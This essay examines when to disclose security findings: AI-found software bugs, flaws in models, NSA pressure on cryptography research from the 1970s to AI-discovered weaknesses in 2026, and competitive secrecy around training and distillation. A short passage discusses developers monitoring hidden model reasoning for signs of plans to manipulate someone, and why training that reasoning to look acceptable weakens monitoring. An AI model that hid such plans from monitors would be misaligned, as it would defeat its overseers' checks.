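Some maintainers have given up on secrecy. The Linux kernel documentation requires anyone who finds a bug with the help of AI to treat it as public. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that "AI detected bugs are pretty much by definition not secret", as Tom's Hardware reports. Part of his complaint was that people who report bugs to a private list can't see what others have already sent, so maintainers waste time on duplicates. Coopersmith (2026) had the impression that the maintainers of several DNS servers, which translate web names into numerical addresses, agreed that private handling no longer served a purpose.

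In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) described fixing a flaw in a web library he maintains. Minutes after he publicly posted the proposed fix, someone was probing his server for the flaw. He also found that his AI agents could find the flaw from a rough idea of it. This is one person's experience, but it fits Anthropic's experiments with patches for Firefox and Windows.

If a rough idea of a flaw is enough to find it, even announcing that the flaw exists may be risky. Willis (2025) announced in July that Project Zero would try naming the vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, while withholding the details. AI agents have become much better at following such clues since that trial began.

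Anthropic uses a method that reveals less but still lets the public hold it to account. For each flaw it publishes a hash, a string of characters that anyone can compute from the full report but that nobody can practically turn back into the report. It names the affected project only when the disclosure period ends. Readers can then compute the hash from the report and confirm that Anthropic hasn't altered the report since publishing the hash.

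### Flaws in the models themselves

Bommasani and colleagues applied a similar distinction to AI policy. They held that general information about risks can be public, but developers need notice of specific flaws before anyone publishes them. They also recommended safe harbors that would protect outside evaluators from legal action when they test models in good faith. Under this approach, a developer still repairing particular failures could report what share of tests its safeguards had failed.

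A model that runs on its developer's own servers is in one respect easier to repair than ordinary software. The developer can change a filter for every user at once, without giving attackers a patch to study or waiting for anyone to install it, so it may need to keep a flaw secret only briefly. Developers of open-weight models don't have this option, because they can't change the copies that people have already downloaded.

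Checking whether a repair has worked can be harder for a model than for ordinary software. A programmer can often find the faulty line of code and correct it, but a developer that retrains a filter on one failure may leave similar failures in place. Publishing the details of an old flaw could therefore still help someone find a new one. That is a reason to withhold those details for longer than in ordinary software, or to give them only to vetted researchers.

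Models from different companies may also share a flaw, since developers use similar methods and data. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* called for a process for developers to tell one another about significant risks and the measures that reduce them. Under such a process, a developer that learned of a serious flaw in its model would tell more people, including its rivals, before it told the public.

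## Cryptography research and requests for secrecy, from the 1970s to December 2026

A programmer can patch a flaw in one program, but a weakness in the mathematics of encryption affects every product that uses the same algorithm, and replacing an algorithm across the internet takes years. The US government also has a stake in cryptography because the National Security Agency (NSA) protects American secrets and breaks foreign codes. The government asked academics to hold back some of their cryptography research in the late 1970s, and in 2026 it reportedly asked AI companies to stop some of their work in the field.

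### The letter of 1977

Until the mid-1970s, almost all advanced American work on cryptography was secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met send each other secret messages. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT devised RSA, a practical system of this kind whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. *Scientific American* described it in August 1977, and MIT offered the technical report to any reader who sent a stamped envelope.

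That July, Joseph Meyer had written to the IEEE, an engineering society about to hold a conference with papers on cryptography. He warned that presenting or publishing such work might break the export regulations, which treated information about encryption like information about weapons. Meyer wrote as an ordinary member of the society, but journalists found that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later concluded that he had acted on his own.

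The letter still led MIT to stop mailing the RSA report for several months while its lawyers studied the regulations. Stanford's lawyers advised Hellman to present two papers in place of his graduate students, who would have been more vulnerable in a court case. The conference went ahead, MIT eventually posted the reports, and the government prosecuted nobody. In 1978 lawyers at the Justice Department advised the White House that making scientists get a licence before publishing ideas about cryptography would violate the First Amendment.

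The government could also use the Invention Secrecy Act, which lets it order patent applicants not to disclose their inventions. In April 1978 it sent such orders to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and to a group in Seattle that had designed an inexpensive voice scrambler. Breaking an order could mean two years in prison. Both recipients protested publicly, and the government withdrew the orders within months.

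Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director since 1977, then took the unusual step of making his case in public. In an interview with *Science* in 1978 and a speech in January 1979, he argued that open research could do damage in two ways. Foreign governments might adopt better ciphers, which the NSA could not read, and published methods might expose weaknesses in American ciphers. Better ciphers would hinder the NSA, but they would also benefit anyone who wants private communications.

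### Voluntary review

In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, brought academics and the NSA's general counsel together in a study group. The NSA wanted a law making review compulsory. The group rejected that and in February 1981 recommended a voluntary trial. Authors would send their papers to the NSA, which could ask for changes or a delay. An author who disagreed could take the dispute to a small advisory committee, and could publish regardless of its advice. Davida, a member of the group, dissented and opposed any restraint.

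The review had little effect. Some researchers sent their papers to the NSA, often at the same time as they sent them to colleagues, and others never took part. The agency objected to few of the papers it received. Meanwhile, the field grew quickly. Cryptographers began an annual conference in Santa Barbara in 1981 and founded an international association the next year.

Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, suggested in 1982 that other sciences adopt similar reviews. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded later that year that in most fields the country gained more security from scientific achievement than from secrecy. In 1985 President Reagan issued a directive that left most federally funded basic research unrestricted and made classification the means of controlling the rest.

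Two later incidents show how hard it was to hold back a paper once people had seen it. In January 1987 the US government issued a secrecy order on a patent application by Shamir and two colleagues in Israel, who had already presented the work at conferences. It withdrew the order within weeks. In 1989 Xerox agreed, at the NSA's request, not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle on fast ciphers. A copy reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on an internet discussion group.

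Open research also produced tools that the government came to rely on. The computer scientist Steve Bellovin recounts one case in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). Two mathematicians, one at a university and one at IBM, independently proposed elliptic-curve cryptography in 1985, and in 2005 the NSA urged organisations to switch to it from RSA, which is less efficient. A decade later, worried about quantum computers, the agency advised those that had not yet switched to wait for something better. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian standards, then ran an open competition and published the replacements in 2024.

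Inman may still have been right about the damage. If other countries adopted ciphers that the NSA couldn't break, the loss of intelligence would itself be secret. The benefits of openness are much easier to see than its harms, so the history may look more favourable to openness than it was.

### A secret that lasted about 16 years

In the early 1970s IBM designed a cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. By 1974 its designers had discovered differential cryptanalysis, a general technique for finding weaknesses in ciphers. The NSA already knew about it. IBM strengthened DES against the technique and, after discussions with the agency, kept the technique and its reasons for the design secret. Revealing them would have helped other countries test and improve their own ciphers.

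Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the technique and published it in 1990. They noticed that DES resisted it unusually well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed that this was deliberate.

The secret therefore lasted about 16 years after IBM's discovery. During that time, outsiders designed ciphers without knowing about the technique. The Japanese company NTT introduced one of these, FEAL, in 1987, and it proved weak against the technique. DES users also suffered, because the NSA had influenced the design and wouldn't explain it. Critics suspected for years that the agency had planted a hidden weakness, when the design was stronger against the technique than they knew.

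Another secret lasted for less time. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British agency GCHQ, devised the equivalent of RSA in 1973, only four years before Rivest, Shamir and Adleman did. GCHQ didn't acknowledge his work until 1997, two decades after the idea became public. These are only two cases, known because the secrets came out, and other secrets may have lasted much longer.

In 1974, few people outside governments knew enough mathematics and cared enough about ciphers to discover what IBM had found. AI models make that expertise much less scarce, so a similar discovery today is unlikely to stay secret for 16 years.

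### A weakness that Anthropic published

By late November 2026 people were guessing that AI companies had secret results. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, noted that cryptography was conspicuously absent from the fields in which the companies had recently published AI-assisted proofs. He thought this was weak evidence of secret results, because breaking encryption requires a new idea, and proving something mathematicians already believe doesn't provide one.

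On November 30 Anthropic published research on lattice cryptography that its AI had helped produce. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and those used in cryptography have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Certain problems about these grids seem too hard even for quantum computers, and NIST chose systems built on those problems as its main post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The new results concern structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes encryption more efficient.

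The results threaten no system in use. Bellovin joked that exploiting them would take a quantum computer "noticeably larger than the size of the universe". *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026) quotes Anthropic as acknowledging that its work has no practical consequences for today's security systems, although it lowered the company's long-term confidence in structured lattices. Ben-Sasson runs StarkWare, a company built on a rival approach to cryptography, so he had a commercial reason to overstate the threat.

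Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that Anthropic showed the papers to the US government and to outside cryptographers in the Cryptography Incident Review Group before publishing them. Publication then let everyone else examine the work. Valsorda (2026) found some reassurance in it, reasoning in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that if AI companies were looking for weaknesses in the new standards and this was the best they had found, the standards were holding up well.

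### A warning without details

On December 2 the NSA told the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It cited both the familiar danger from quantum computers and discoveries, disclosed by AI companies, that affect some cryptography in use. In a joint statement, the NSA, the government's cybersecurity agency and the White House cyber office said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

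The agencies didn't say what the discoveries were. That same day, eight technology companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, supported the call to upgrade. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, confirming that his company had received a briefing. Prince called it "a big deal" but said he couldn't yet give all the details.

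Some news reports connected the warning to Anthropic's lattice papers, and *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) presented it as a response to them. But the NSA was telling people to adopt the lattice standards faster, which would have been odd advice if the agency had just learned that the standards were weak. The *Financial Times* reported on December 3 that unpublished work had prompted the warning.

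The *New York Times* reported the same day that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency wanted any further work to stay within a small team that coordinated closely with it, according to Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. A later Reuters story, carried by The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cites anonymous sources who say that Anthropic had held off such work since October and that Google's work had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, was less certain that every company had complied.

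Anthropic and OpenAI gave their own account on December 5, in a joint statement on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026). They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies also said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

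They also said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later, with the most critical systems moving sooner. They announced no pause in research and gave no date for publishing the findings.

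### Why the companies published one finding and withheld the other

Capable AI models contributed to both discoveries, and Anthropic was involved in both. The danger to systems in use and the time needed to replace them better explain why Anthropic released one and withheld the other. A rule of publishing less as models improve would not explain the difference by itself. Ordinary software flaws, which developers handle through coordinated disclosure, are a useful third case.

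| Finding | Danger to systems in use | Time to repair or replace | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice results | None with any foreseeable computer | Years | The full papers |
| Ordinary software flaw | Real, often immediate | Usually days to months | Details after a fix or a deadline |
| Withheld weaknesses | Not immediate, size undisclosed | Months to years | That they exist, and which standards are unaffected |

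A finding stays secret longest when it could eventually harm systems that people can't replace quickly, which fits all three cases. Danger and replacement time are both needed to explain the difference. Replacing the lattice standards would also take years, but Anthropic could publish its results because nobody can use them to attack anything. A serious flaw in a web browser may be more urgent than the withheld weaknesses, but researchers still publish it within months because people can update browsers quickly.

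Three cases are too few to establish the rule, and outsiders can't see how dangerous the withheld findings are. The NSA might also want to keep the weaknesses secret so that it can use them to read other countries' messages. In *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, Wheatley (2026) quotes the security researcher Christopher Soghoian on the agency: "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield".

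The NSA's public warning partly counts against that explanation. An agency that mainly wanted to exploit the weaknesses would have had good reason to stay quiet, because everyone who upgrades becomes harder to spy on. But the NSA could still exploit them against anyone slow to upgrade. It could want both to protect users and to exploit the weaknesses, and together those motives would lead it to publish a warning without the method.

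### How long old messages stay exposed

Someone can record encrypted messages today and read them years later, after finding a way to break the encryption. Unlike with most software, a later upgrade won't fix the problem, because it can't protect copies that an adversary already has. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting such material.

The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for this. Let *x* be the number of years for which messages must stay secret, *y* the number of years until users replace the old encryption, and *z* the number of years until attackers can break it. Some messages are in danger if

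*x* + *y* > *z*

A message sent *u* years from now must stay secret until year *u* + *x*, so it is in danger if *u* is greater than *z* − *x*. Users keep sending messages with the old encryption until year *y*, so the exposed messages cover a period of *x* + *y* − *z* years, some of which may already have passed.

In this invented example, messages must stay secret for 10 years. Users would take 5 years to upgrade without a warning, 3 with one, and 2 if the method were published. In the first column of results, attackers would need 12 years on their own, 11 with the hint in the warning, or 4 with the published method. In the second, they have already discovered the method and need 4 years whatever anyone publishes.

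| Policy | Years of messages exposed if attackers don't know the method | Years of messages exposed if they do |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 3 | 11 |
| Warn, but withhold the method | 2 | 9 |
| Publish the method | 8 | 8 |

If attackers don't know the method, a warning without details is the best policy and full publication is by far the worst. If they already know it, full publication is slightly better than a warning, because users upgrade sooner. Saying nothing is never the best choice in this example. So the disagreement about secrecy is largely about whether attackers already know the method. Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs", which gives everyone a reason to hurry but also a reason to doubt that the secret will last.

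How long messages must stay secret matters just as much. Bellovin notes that the NSA wants to protect some secrets for 75 years or more, whereas he doesn't much care who can read his Amazon purchase history in 75 years. A government that sent a 75-year secret with the affected encryption has to worry even if an attack is decades away. Publishing the method could still expose such secrets long after everyone had upgraded, since it might be used to decrypt old recorded messages. This gives some support to the strong thesis, though it concerns the method and not the fact that a weakness exists.

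Digital signatures, which show that a message or software update is genuine, are different because a recording of an old signature is usually of little use to an attacker. The main danger is therefore that the old system is still in use when an attack becomes practical. Once users have replaced it, there is much less reason to keep the attack method secret.

### The time needed to replace encryption

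Experience suggests that organisations are slow to change their security systems. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, gives the example of DNSSEC, which protects the internet's address system against forged entries. US agencies had a deadline of December 2009 to adopt it, and almost 17 years later some federal domains still hadn't. Some equipment can't change its algorithm without new hardware, and a warning now lets buyers refuse it.

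The official timetables are also long. Matishak and Martin report in *Feds* that an executive order from June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, and until 2031 to change their digital signatures. The British government set organisations a target of January 2031 for finishing their most important upgrades.

But replacement time isn't fixed. Anthropic and OpenAI cut their own schedules from several years to about seven months once they knew about the weaknesses. Hospitals and small towns have far less money and expertise and may be unable to move as fast, but the two companies' schedules show that part of the delay comes from priorities. Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (2026), in *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You*, point out that better algorithms already exist and that the industry mainly needs an urgent push to adopt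 them. They advise people who use ordinary apps and browsers just to keep their software up to date.

Crypto-agility is the ability to switch cryptographic algorithms without rebuilding the systems that use them. The more agile systems are, the less time anyone has to withhold a discovery like this one. That favours the conditional thesis, because the secrecy needed would depend on how well people had prepared as well as on how capable the models were.

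### Careful disclosure and slower research

The day before the joint statement, Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the 2012 Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, distinguished between delaying publication and not doing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supported careful disclosure of discoveries that could threaten systems in use, particularly when people need time to assess and repair them, but opposed slowing the research itself. She argued that cryptography became strong through decades of open attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

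Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells products for computing on encrypted data. Most such systems use structured lattices, so her company has an interest in both continued research and public confidence in lattices. Her argument about research doesn't depend on that interest, and Bellovin, Valsorda and Ben-Sasson agree with her that the lattice papers pose no practical threat. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her approvingly in their statement, even though they had reportedly paused some of the research she wanted to continue.

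VandeHei reports that US intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. The companies had told the government that they hadn't cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. Keeping a result out of journals doesn't stop a spy from copying it from a company's computers, so officials have a reason to slow the research itself and prevent there being a result to steal.

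Whether a pause makes people safer depends on whether a rival is more likely to steal the method or to discover it. Wheatley reports that some experts put the best Chinese models only about 90 days behind the leading American ones, and that Anthropic's researchers worried the pause would let Chinese companies catch up. That estimate may not apply to mathematics this specialised, but the pause began in October and had already used up more than a month of whatever lead there was. A pause also hurts defenders, because they can't replace vulnerable cryptography in time if nobody on their side has found the weakness.

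Better security at both companies would reduce the risk of theft without stopping the work, and both say they have tightened it. The NSA reportedly asked for a small, coordinated team, a compromise that would let the research continue while limiting how many people know the results. This would be safer than an open programme only if the team worked on the weaknesses most likely to matter and the government passed on the team's warnings.

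Reuters reported that by December 6 the NSA was considering stricter rules, under which researchers doing sensitive cryptography at AI companies might need security clearances and the agency would see important findings first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees what and when in this field. Critics replied that researchers abroad would continue their work, and Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Critics also said that foreign employees could lose access even to their own work.

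The proposal goes further than the 1981 arrangement, under which academics could ignore the NSA's advice and publish. Reuters couldn't establish whether the new rules would be compulsory or who would enforce them. Even if they're voluntary, AI companies may find it harder to refuse a request than professors did, because they depend on the government in other ways, including its secret reviews of unreleased models. In the 1990s the government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption and largely failed, partly because programmers could publish their code anywhere. Only a few companies can train a frontier model, so controls on AI might work better, at least until others catch up.

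### Checking a secret warning

When a warning lacks details, people have to trust whoever issues it. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that the government wouldn't say which encryption was weak and that, as he understood it, the experts who knew had promised to keep quiet. NIST's only statement named no algorithms. The most useful technical information came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust.

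They have reasons for that distrust. The suspicions about differential cryptanalysis and DES turned out to be wrong, but documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 revived suspicions about a random number generator the NSA had promoted, and NIST advised people to stop using it. Outsiders couldn't tell at the time which of the NSA's advice was sound.

In December 2026, experts who read the same guidance came to different conclusions. Valsorda inferred from the algorithms it listed that a widely used size of elliptic-curve encryption was probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst was less sure, because the NSA's older guidance had already recommended the same alternatives. He noted that the agencies hadn't said which algorithms were affected, how much protection they had lost or what an attack would cost, and that no one could tell from the public wording who was right.

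The confusion reached people who had received a private briefing. Prince first told organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was at risk. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, notes that Prince later told them instead to follow the NSA's guidelines, which Shostack didn't find very clear. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, lost more than 20% of its value, according to Wheatley.

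Valsorda and Hurst still agreed that organisations should start using the new standards quickly. Most can follow that advice without knowing the method. The missing details matter more to those that can't upgrade everything at once and have to choose what to replace first. They would benefit much more from knowing which algorithms are affected than from an explanation of how the weaknesses work. But attackers would then also know where to look, and those with capable models may need only that hint to find the weaknesses.

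Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, argued that responsible communication can mean waiting. A mathematical breakthrough doesn't necessarily break a working system, and rumours had made people far more frightened than the public evidence justified. Her argument is strongest while experts are still working out what a finding means, and weaker once the government has told everyone to act on it.

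Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the discovery was new and valid. The NSA had briefed his agency. This confirmation from outside the companies and the US government makes it unlikely that the companies invented or badly exaggerated the result, but Britain is a close intelligence ally of the United States and has its own code-breakers, so the confirmation isn't fully independent.

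Anthropic could offer stronger evidence without revealing the method by publishing a hash of the cryptographic findings, as it already does for software flaws. People could then check the full report against the hash later. But the hash would show that the discovery came before a certain date, and the companies have said they won't give exact timelines. The companies could also commit to a date for publishing the details, or at least for an independent review of whether publication is safe yet. Without a date, they have less reason to reconsider the secrecy after most people have upgraded.

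## The competition argument: what rivals learn from disclosure

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published about 100 pages on what the model could do and where it failed, but almost nothing on how it had built the model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) leaves out the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the amount of computation, the makeup of the dataset and the training method. It attributes these omissions to "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". OpenAI planned to give more details to outsiders who could advise it on weighing these two concerns against the scientific value of openness.

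One graph in the report shows how selectively a company can withhold information. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, by fitting a curve to small models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of the computation. The graph shows that the prediction was accurate, but it gives computation only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can't tell how much GPT-4 needed.

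### Two reasons for the same silence

Outsiders can't easily tell whether competition or safety mattered more to OpenAI, because a training method that helps a rival build a competing product could also help a careless developer build a dangerous one. The system card published with the report also warned that a race between developers could lower safety standards. If so, a company can say that protecting its lead also protects the public, as in Bostrom's argument that a leader needs time to make its system safe.

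Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason for withholding information as competition, though he expected that to change as models became more capable.

Companies seldom explain their secrecy so frankly, and when they don't, the best evidence of their reasons comes from withheld details that matter only to safety or only to competition, such as the name of a cloud provider. Once anyone can download a better model, an old model's size and training method are hardly dangerous, so a developer that still withholds them probably has a reason other than safety. But by then the details are of little use to rivals either, and perhaps nobody at the company has bothered to publish them.

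### Why silence should be hard to keep up

In the simplest form of economists' theory of disclosure, nearly all sellers volunteer information about their quality. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the theory in 1981. In a simple example, the quality of companies is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Quality here means something buyers can't see, such as how carefully a developer tested its model for dangerous behavior. Each company knows its own quality, can prove it for free, and sells at a price equal to the quality that buyers expect.

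If every company stayed silent, buyers would expect the average quality, 0.5. Any company above 0.5 would then gain by disclosing. Buyers would realise that the remaining silent companies were between 0 and 0.5 and expect 0.25 from them, so those above 0.25 would disclose too. This would continue until only a company with a quality of 0 had nothing to gain by disclosing.

The theory assumes that buyers know the company has the information, and that they can understand and trust it. Many people who use a chatbot have never heard of a system card, so they don't think less of a developer that fails to publish one.

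In 1983 Robert Verrecchia added a proprietary cost of disclosure. Call it *c*. A company of quality *q* then gets *q* − *c* if it discloses. If all companies below some level *t* stay silent, buyers expect *t*/2 from them. A company exactly at *t* does equally well either way, so

*t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*

Companies below 2*c* stay silent, and those above it disclose.

| Cost of disclosing | Companies that stay silent | Quality buyers expect from them |
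|---|---|---|
| 0 | None above 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | Lowest 20% | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | Lowest 40% | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | Lowest 80% | 0.4 |
| 0.5 or more | All | 0.5 |

If disclosure costs 0.2, a company of quality 0.3 would get only 0.1 by disclosing, but it can sell at 0.2 by staying silent. A company of quality 0.7 gets 0.5 by disclosing, so it does better to disclose. As the cost rises, silence also becomes a weaker sign of low quality, because better companies join the silent group.

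In Verrecchia's model the weakest companies stay silent, whereas in AI the companies with the best models have become some of the most secretive about training. The model can produce this pattern if disclosure has a higher cost for the leaders than for everyone else. If the cost stays at 0.2 for most companies but rises to 0.9 for the best tenth, which have the most to lose from imitators, the best tenth stay silent too. Buyers can't tell them from the worst, so they expect a quality of about 0.39 from any silent company. This makes it easier for mediocre companies to hide, and a company outside the top tenth now discloses only if its quality is at least 0.59, up from 0.4.

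### Whether capability raises the cost

Better models earn more money, so a company that helps its rivals by disclosing can lose more to them. But if the market doubles, the company also has twice as much to gain by winning buyers' trust, so the same companies disclose as before. For competition to make companies disclose less as models improve, the losses to imitators have to grow faster than the gains from trust.

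Disclosure may now help rivals more because of how developers improve their models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had each used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, often far fewer. These included models that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, explained that most of the growth in capability now came from better algorithms. A paper that explains the leader's methods is worth much more to a rival when progress depends mainly on ideas than when it depends mainly on buying more chips, which the rival would still need after reading the paper.

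Other evidence weakens the competition argument. Open-weight models now match the scores of closed ones within a few months, so a secret may lose most of its value before a rival could have used it in a new training run. Researchers also take what they know with them when they change companies, so secrecy mostly delays competitors with few experienced staff, which are the least likely to threaten the leader.

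Disclosure can expose a developer to lawsuits, whether or not it has rivals. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion in 2025, after writers accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. A detailed list of training data can help people bring such a suit, so even a developer with no competitors and a weak model could have good reason to be vague. The legal cost depends on what the developer copied, not on how capable the model is. A regulator deciding what is safe to disclose would have little reason to count this cost as a harm, since the writers gain what the company loses.

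The model also leaves out everyone who isn't a buyer. Researchers and the public benefit from disclosure but don't pay for it, so a company may stay silent even when disclosure would do more good than harm overall.

### Distillation and hidden reasoning

Rivals can learn from a model's answers as well as from its developer's documents. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Those outputs are especially useful if they include the reasoning the original model writes while working towards an answer, because the new model can then learn the steps as well as the result.

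DeepSeek measured the effect in its January 2025 paper on R1, a reasoning model. It trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1. One of these, built on a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model, solved 72.6% of the problems from an American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek trained the same Alibaba model by trial and error, without R1's examples, the model solved 47%.

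When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, in *Learning to reason with LLMs*, it hid the model's reasoning and showed users only a model-written summary. OpenAI said it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to monitor the reasoning for signs of problems such as plans to manipulate someone. Monitoring works best if the developer doesn't train the reasoning to look acceptable, and OpenAI didn't want to show users reasoning without that training.

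Monitoring is a weak reason for hiding a model's reasoning from users, because a developer could show it to them and not train the model on their reactions. The developer would have to tolerate some embarrassing passages, and complaints might create pressure to train them away. Competition is the simpler explanation. In January 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's product chief, told users on Reddit that showing all of the reasoning would lead to "competitive distillation".

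R1 had come out that month with its reasoning visible to everyone, and users liked seeing it. In February OpenAI began showing its o3-mini model's reasoning in more detail. Sam Altman had given R1 some of the credit for this change. Competition can therefore also make a company disclose more, if customers value what a rival shows them.

Anthropic showed the raw reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, but began summarising long passages when it released Claude 4 in May. Google replaced Gemini's raw reasoning with summaries the same month. Willison wrote that by 2026 developers were sending customers the raw text only in encrypted form, and that researchers had recovered some of it through a weakness the companies have since fixed.

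In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Earlier that month, OpenAI had told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distill OpenAI's models, and Google had reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning.

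Lichtenberg (2026) placed the accusation in a long debate about what separates fraud from standard industry practice. Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate method that companies routinely use on their own models. It complained that the three developers had broken its terms of service and its restrictions on where people may use Claude. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the three companies' models improved from them.

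A rival can train a better model on the raw reasoning of a more capable one, so developers have more reason to hide that reasoning from anonymous customers as their models improve. This reason doesn't apply to an auditor or vetted researcher who has agreed not to train a model on the text. It also does little to justify shorter system cards, because the developers that Anthropic accused were using the product itself.

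### DeepSeek's openness and Meta's retreat

DeepSeek has published far more about its training methods than the American companies that accuse it of copying them. Its December 2024 report on V3, the model on which it built R1, gave the number of parameters (671 billion, of which 37 billion are active at a time), the amount of training data (14.8 trillion tokens) and the computing time (2.788 million chip-hours). At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, training cost $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. The report also described the engineering that kept the cost low. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in September 2025. DeepSeek also let other developers distill R1. It disclosed much less about the sources of its data, which is one reason for its low score in the transparency index.

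In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, argued that keeping a fast-changing technology closed gives a company only a temporary advantage, and that publishing helps it attract talent. But DeepSeek had no lead to give away, and as a challenger with few paying customers, it had much to gain from attention. Its openness is therefore limited evidence of how much a market leader could disclose without weakening its position.

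Meta once made a similar calculation. In July 2024 it released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B with a long technical paper, which reported that training took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, argued that openness did little harm to Meta's business because the company didn't make its money by selling access to models. He added that the field was so competitive that releasing one model wouldn't lose Meta much of an advantage.

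A year later Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. In April 2026 the company launched Muse Spark and kept the weights private, though it hoped to open later versions.

Zuckerberg's explanation fits the argument that greater capability requires more secrecy, but Meta's position in the market does not. Llama 4 had disappointed many users in the spring of 2025, and Meta was behind OpenAI, Google and Anthropic when it became more secretive. DeepSeek, whose models were at least as strong as Meta's, continued to release their weights. Meta had also started spending heavily to hire researchers for a new laboratory, which gave it more reason to want revenue from its models. Another possible explanation, based on Verrecchia's model, is that a company with disappointing results has less to gain by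 describing them.

### Two leaders publish their progress

OpenAI and Anthropic had a lead to protect in late 2026, when each published a record of its pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. AI companies had treated pretraining loss figures as some of their most sensitive information.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went first, on November 22, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He acknowledged that the record "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed that. He wanted developers to adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and stay within them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

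OpenAI measured the loss on samples of its own code that it kept out of training. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that this loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the 13 models in the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the figures as rare evidence from a closed company that pretraining was still improving.

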